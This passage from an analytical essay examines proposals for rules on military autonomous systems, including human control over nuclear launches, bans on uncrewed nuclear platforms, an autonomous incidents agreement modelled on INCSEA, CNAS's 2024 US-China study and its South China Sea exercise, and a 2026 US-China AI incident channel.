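Later statements have been broader and vaguer. After Xi visited Donald Trump at the White House in September 2026, the Chinese government said that "AI must be kept under human control", in a sentence that does not mention weapons. The American account, quoted by Lonergan, announced a dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for reporting incidents. The two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*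 (Voice of America, 2026) found no such agreement in the written statements. The 2024 sentence is still the two governments' most specific joint statement on AI and nuclear launches, and it is a statement of policy that either could drop.

### Nuclear weapons on uncrewed platforms

The second nuclear measure would ban uncrewed bombers, submarines and other recoverable platforms that carry nuclear weapons. It would not cover missiles, bombs or torpedoes, which make a one-way trip and have never had crews. Horowitz and Scharre want people aboard because a crew can physically prevent a launch even if the software fails or a hacker takes over the radio link.

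In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a platform, and they thought a ban would be easier while nobody had one. American commanders also seemed sympathetic. General Robin Rand, then head of Air Force Global Strike Command, said in 2016 that the Air Force was planning a crewed B-21 bomber and that he liked having "the man in the loop", particularly for nuclear missions.

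The ban would deny some states a possible way to protect their nuclear weapons. An uncrewed submarine might stay hidden for years, and an uncrewed bomber that refuelled in the air might fly for weeks. A country with only a few nuclear weapons could find such platforms attractive because they would make it harder for an enemy to destroy all its weapons in a first strike. Horowitz and Scharre note that states could leave the agreement later if they came to think these platforms were necessary and safe. The option to leave makes the agreement easier to sign but less reassuring.

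Russia has shown the most interest. In 2012 its air force raised the possibility of an uncrewed bomber after 2040, and in 2018 Vladimir Putin described a nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, Poseidon. He announced a test of Poseidon in October 2025, but in spring 2026 Horowitz wrote that people disagreed about whether the system existed and how close it was to deployment.

The ban may not cover Poseidon. Horowitz calls it more a torpedo than a platform, which would put it among the permitted one-way weapons. But he also says that in theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years. During that time it would pose much the same danger as an uncrewed submarine, because there would be no crew to stop a mistaken attack. A ban based on whether a vehicle is recoverable could miss this danger, so negotiators might do better to limit how long a nuclear weapon can operate without people nearby.

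### Which states would accept these limits

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz argues that a state's willingness to limit automation in its nuclear forces depends mainly on how confident it is that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (its second-strike capability). A state that is sure it can retaliate has little to gain from a faster or more automatic system and a lot to lose if the system fails, but one that fears losing its weapons or leaders in a first strike may decide the risk is worth taking. On this view, the United States can accept limits fairly easily, while North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would find automation more tempting.

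Horowitz explains Russia's interest in uncrewed nuclear platforms differently. Russia sees its conventional forces as weaker than America's, so it may rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war. This explanation is plausible, but it means that confidence in retaliation does not by itself explain Russia's interest, which is the most prominent case. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their own soldiers may prefer machines that cannot disobey an order to launch. But leaders of all kinds dislike giving up control over whether a war escalates.

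Horowitz acknowledges that the evidence is thin. The early promises from the United States, Britain and France fit the theory, but those governments may have promised only what they already intended to do. A better test would be whether a state that felt vulnerable accepted the same limits.

A country's confidence that its nuclear forces would survive an attack can also change. Drones and AI might help a country track a rival's mobile missile launchers, and networks of underwater sensors might help it follow submarines. Horowitz doubts that this will soon put most arsenals at risk, because launchers can move before a strike arrives and sensors at sea face limits on power and communication. But a rival that came to believe, even wrongly, that its submarines were no longer safe would have a stronger reason to automate retaliation, even if the country tracking them had kept its own promise of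 human control.

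## How analysts and governments responded to the incidents agreement

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), set up by Congress and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, took up the idea within two months. In the chapter of its March 2021 final report titled *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commission cited Horowitz and Scharre and suggested that the United States, Russia and China could develop an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on INCSEA.

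The chapter mentions the agreement only briefly, under one of its five formal recommendations, as an example of what talks with Russia and China might eventually produce. Another example was "automated escalation tripwires", which would keep a system from escalating a conflict in specified situations until a person stepped in. The commissioners wanted to use an existing US-Russian security dialogue and create a similar one with China, which they said had resisted the idea for nearly a decade.

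The commissioners' arguments are somewhat inconsistent. They opposed a ban on autonomous weapons partly because nobody could verify it without short-notice access to the weapons' code, and partly because Russian and Chinese promises would probably be empty. The first objection is weaker against an incidents agreement, since ships can watch how other ships behave, but the second applies just as much unless Moscow and Beijing care more about preventing accidents than about limiting weapons.

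The commission was also not an independent judge of the idea, because Scharre and Horowitz had both been consultants to it. Scharre disclosed this at a March 2021 event, recorded in CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Role of Confidence-Building Measures* (2021). Horowitz said the commissioners had "picked up some of those ideas based on their own research" and had written whatever they wanted after hearing his advice.

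Other readers cared more about the commission's views on weapons. Helen Toner, then director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said at the same event that several people, some of them in Europe, had read the report as strongly favouring autonomous weapons. A legal critique in Just Security argued that the commission could have looked harder at how unpredictable weapons would affect civilians and international law. The incidents agreement does not answer that criticism, because it would protect warships and aircraft from one another outside war, while the critics are worried about people in war zones.

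The panel also discussed whether states should wait to make promises until they can be verified. Toner thought declarations could be useful without verification, but wanted researchers to work on verification methods. She described ways for a computer to check a system without showing people its contents, much as a sniffer dog can alert airport officers to an unopened bag. Vignard did not want states to wait, and thought some maritime systems would suit tripwires. Horowitz pointed to the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification system but helped create a strong norm. He conceded that the lack of verification had perhaps made violations more likely.

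### Later versions of the proposal

In June 2023 Lauren Kahn, then a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, argued that it was a good time to pursue an Autonomous Incidents Agreement. She reasoned that AI had become good enough for military use, but its eventual military forms were still uncertain and could be influenced. She also pointed to work that an agreement could build on, including a model regulatory framework for uncrewed aircraft that the International Civil Aviation Organization was preparing.

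This argument leaves out a risk of writing rules early. Negotiators who don't yet know how navies will use a machine may repeat the mistake of the submarine rules, which required submarines to behave like surface ships. But if negotiators wait, navies will already have bought their fleets and written their tactics, so they will have more to lose from any restriction.

A workshop held by OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab extended the idea from vehicles to foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, quoted Horowitz and Scharre's proposal while discussing how states and companies might share information about accidents. Participants suggested a database of international security incidents that foundation models had caused, and perhaps a body to respond to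 them, like the emergency teams that handle computer security breaches.

Shoker and colleagues do not settle what would count as an incident. A collision is easy to recognise, but a model might turn out to have a dangerous new ability, such as designing a biochemical agent, that no one has used. People might also use a model that works as intended to spread disinformation on a large scale. Shoker and colleagues distinguish these two cases but do not decide which of them states should report. They also do not resolve why a company or government would report its own failures, or how it could do so accurately while protecting trade secrets and users' privacy.

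Horowitz later proposed a more modest version of the agreement. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, he makes sharing information the agreement's main purpose and suggests building it on existing US-China talks about maritime incidents. He also writes that INCSEA reduced the risk of accidental conflict "albeit mildly", whereas he and Scharre had cited its "quiet success" in 2021. In spring 2026, five years after first proposing the agreement and after two years in a senior Pentagon post, he still called it a possibility to negotiate towards.

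Confidence-building measures in general made some progress at the United Nations, though this fell far short of negotiating rules for encounters at sea. According to UNIDIR (2024), they were on the provisional timetable of the expert group on autonomous weapons for March 2024.

### CNAS's 2024 study

Thomas Shugart developed the proposal in the most detail in a 2024 study for CNAS. He concentrated on the United States and China, on ships and aircraft, and on the next five to fifteen years. He also changed the rules' scope from autonomous systems to all uncrewed ones, including remotely steered ones.

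Shugart sorted the possible subjects of an agreement by whether other states could check them, and he put the degree of autonomy among those they could not. A remotely controlled boat and an autonomous one can look identical because the difference is in their software. Many vehicles may also be both, since a remotely controlled boat may start to operate autonomously when an enemy jams its link.

| Other states can probably check | Other states probably cannot check |
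|---|---|
| Whether some vehicles carry weapons, and of what type | Whether a vehicle is autonomous or remotely controlled |
| Where a vehicle is and how it moves | How it would respond to an attack or a close approach |
| How it behaves in routine encounters | How its government would react to losing it |
| Its markings and lights | Who owns it, and whether a state or a contractor operates it |
| What it broadcasts by voice or data link | How many vehicles are in an area, and whether any carries a nuclear weapon |

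Several of Horowitz and Scharre's ideas depend on things in the right-hand column, which states cannot readily verify. Nobody could check whether a marking that indicates autonomy is accurate, or test a promise not to fire first until someone had fired. Shugart also breaks his own rule by recommending a ban on nuclear weapons aboard uncrewed vehicles, although he lists their presence in the same column.

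He wanted to build on agreements that the two navies already use: the 2014 US-China memorandum, a 2015 supplement on encounters between aircraft, and the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which navies around the western Pacific adopted in 2014. All of them draw on the general rules for preventing collisions. Some of those rules, such as the duty to keep a lookout, make no sense for a vessel with nobody aboard.

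Shugart notes that the 2014 memorandum says neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without permission. The memorandum does not clearly cover uncrewed vessels. If it had, China's seizure of an American underwater drone in 2016 would have been harder to defend.

Shugart's plan has three steps:

1. The United States declares that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed vehicles. Allies and partners make matching declarations, and he names nine candidates, from Australia and Japan to Indonesia and the Philippines.
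2. Washington and Beijing make small changes to their existing agreements through the maritime talks they already hold.
3. The two governments negotiate a fuller set of rules. They would provide radio frequencies for contacting uncrewed vehicles where feasible, avoid blinding the sensors that these vehicles use to navigate, and keep nuclear weapons off them.

Either side could suspend the measures, except for the nuclear ban, at any time. This makes the plan easier to accept, but it also lets a government drop the rules just as a crisis begins. The suspension might at least warn the other side that something had changed, though it might also look like preparation for an attack.

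### The South China Sea exercise

CNAS tested a draft of the study at a workshop in Washington in 2023. Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, an account by a participant, describes the attendees as current and former officials, military officers, academics and staff from AI companies. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, ran the exercise. In its scenario, set in 2030, China was holding live-fire drills in the Spratly Islands and the United States was sending ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both countries had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area.

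The participants split into groups and considered how the crisis might develop depending on which confidence-building measures the two countries had already adopted. The organisers could compare the measures this way, but they could not tell how well any of them would work. Differences between groups may have come from the people in them, and participants at a workshop in Washington could only guess how Chinese commanders would respond.

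According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused to, or agreed and then cheated. Shugart also wrote that the measures might not work in a severe crisis. Both conclusions can hold if the rules mainly prevent trouble in ordinary times, but failure in a severe crisis would be a serious limit on an idea meant to stop crises from turning into wars.

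Shugart argues that the United States would give up little by acting alone, because it would probably program its vehicles to behave this way anyway. He also thinks that a declaration would put pressure on China and that predictable American vehicles would at least not add to the confusion. But if the vehicles would behave the same way without a declaration, making one would help only by telling other navies what to expect, and only if they believed it. Shugart admits that China might become more suspicious of rules that the United States had written first.

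Shugart also argues that losing a drone causes less public anger than losing a crew, so governments may be able to use drones to threaten each other, and even destroy a few, without going to war. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation. An agreement that treated an attack on a drone like an attack on a crewed ship could remove the half-rung, because signatories would find the loss harder to ignore. Drafters could avoid this by protecting drones from interference without specifying how a state should respond to losing one.

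### Supporters and outsiders

Much of the support came from a small, connected group. Kahn had already written with Horowitz on the same subject. Shugart wrote his study for Scharre's institute, CNAS, and Scharre helped lead the workshop discussions and later interviewed him at the CNAS launch event. Founders Pledge, a philanthropic organisation, had given CNAS $100,000 to explore the agreement, and another fund added $100,000 on its advice. Founders Pledge had also funded the Berkeley lab that held the workshop with OpenAI, and two people who worked at CNAS co-wrote that workshop's proceedings. The endorsements are therefore less independent than their number suggests, though this does not make the idea wrong.

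The field was also very small. One participant at the CNAS workshop said that people had probably spent more hours thinking about such measures that day than in all the time before. That is a rough estimate, but the field's small size helps explain why the same names keep appearing.

Chinese views appear in this literature mostly through American accounts, though Zhou Bo's 2020 article is an exception. In 2021 Scharre said that the Chinese military experts he had met in unofficial talks sounded much like American ones, wary of binding limits and worried about keeping control of their weapons. Shugart, drawing on research by Tong Zhao, is less encouraging about verification. China tends to see inspections as an advantage for the stronger side, and as something countries do once they already trust each other. Western governments usually propose inspections to build that trust, so China could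 reject an American offer because the trust doesn't yet exist.

### What happens when a state wants to break the rules

The main objection to the proposal is that rules of the road help only states that want to avoid a collision. The history of US-China agreements considerably supports this objection. Three years after the 1998 agreement on maritime talks, a Chinese fighter hit an American EP-3 surveillance aircraft. The Chinese pilot died, and the American crew made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China detained them. After the 2014 memorandum, American and Chinese warships nearly collided in the South China Sea in 2018, and in June 2023 the United States accused a Chinese warship of passing an American destroyer unsafely in the Taiwan Strait.

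Better wording would probably not have solved this. Shugart thinks Beijing makes encounters seem risky to discourage American operations near its coast. If so, a rule that made encounters safer would deprive China of a useful tool. Pedrozo makes a similar argument against a US-China INCSEA, that the two countries lack the shared interest on which the US-Soviet agreement rested.

The same disagreement affects hotlines. Shugart says that Chinese officials treat military contacts as a reward for good American behaviour, and so cut them off when relations are bad. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, the Chinese military refused a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. One researcher whom Shoker and colleagues cite suggested instead that Chinese officers try to avoid being blamed for a mistake. An agreement could help with the fear of blame by making calls routine,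 but could do little about a deliberate refusal.

When Indian and Chinese soldiers clashed on their disputed border in 2020, they mostly kept to the restraint on firearms in their border agreements and fought with fists and clubs. But Shugart reports Indian complaints that both sides now break the agreements regularly, and warns that one violation can weaken respect for the other rules. The restraint on firearms was simple, and each side could see whether the other was following it. This suggests that a few obvious rules for machines would work better than a long code, though India and China have long experience of their disputed border and may not be typical.

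The Black Sea collision of March 2023 supports both sides of the argument. Shugart points to it as a gap in INCSEA, but he also says in the study for CNAS that confidence-building measures probably would not have prevented it, because nothing stops a state that wants to violate an agreement. Closing the gap would at least give American officials a specific breach to raise at the annual INCSEA review, where such complaints sometimes changed how pilots flew in the 1980s.

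None of these cases began with an autonomous vehicle making a mistake that the other side took for an attack, the danger Horowitz and Scharre most wanted to reduce. We can therefore learn a lot from them about how states treat rules they dislike, but very little about how an incidents agreement would handle a genuine accident. Kahn may be right that such accidents will happen eventually, but that doesn't show that an agreement would work.

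### The 2026 incident channel

Governments have come closest to the proposal with the channel for AI incidents that the United States announced, together with a dialogue on "super intelligence", after Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The channel resembles the reporting side of INCSEA, in which naval attachés pass on complaints. *Trust by Design*, a paper on AI in military applications, had also called for incident notification protocols between states, notably the United States and China.

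A communication channel is useful after something has gone wrong. It does not set how far a robot boat must stay from a destroyer, or help the destroyer's captain predict what the boat will do when he warns it off. The general statements about human control that followed the Shenzhen talks in November don't do this either. The channel's usefulness will also depend on whether both governments use it when relations are bad, and the balloon episode is not a good precedent.

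A channel could, however, cover some incidents that rules of the road would not. CNN reported in September 2026 that the United States had nearly launched a boarding operation because of a chatbot's error. A rule about how drones behave would not have applied, because the error was in information that people were about to act on. The 2014 memorandum restricts the boarding of military vessels but does not address software that might prompt a boarding.

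People have long acted on bad information from military computers. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes, working with its Aegis combat system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down, killing 290 people. According to Shoker and colleagues, the commander of a nearby American ship had correctly identified the plane as civilian but trusted Aegis more than his own judgement. Because the Vincennes had a crew, rules limited to uncrewed vehicles would not have applied to it.

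To cover such cases, the two governments would have to define an incident by what the software contributed to it, whether or not an uncrewed vehicle was present. That definition would be harder to apply, because a country whose ship was boarded by mistake would see armed sailors but might never learn that a chatbot was involved. It would have to rely on the other government to admit the error, and a government that had stopped the operation in time would have little reason to mention it.
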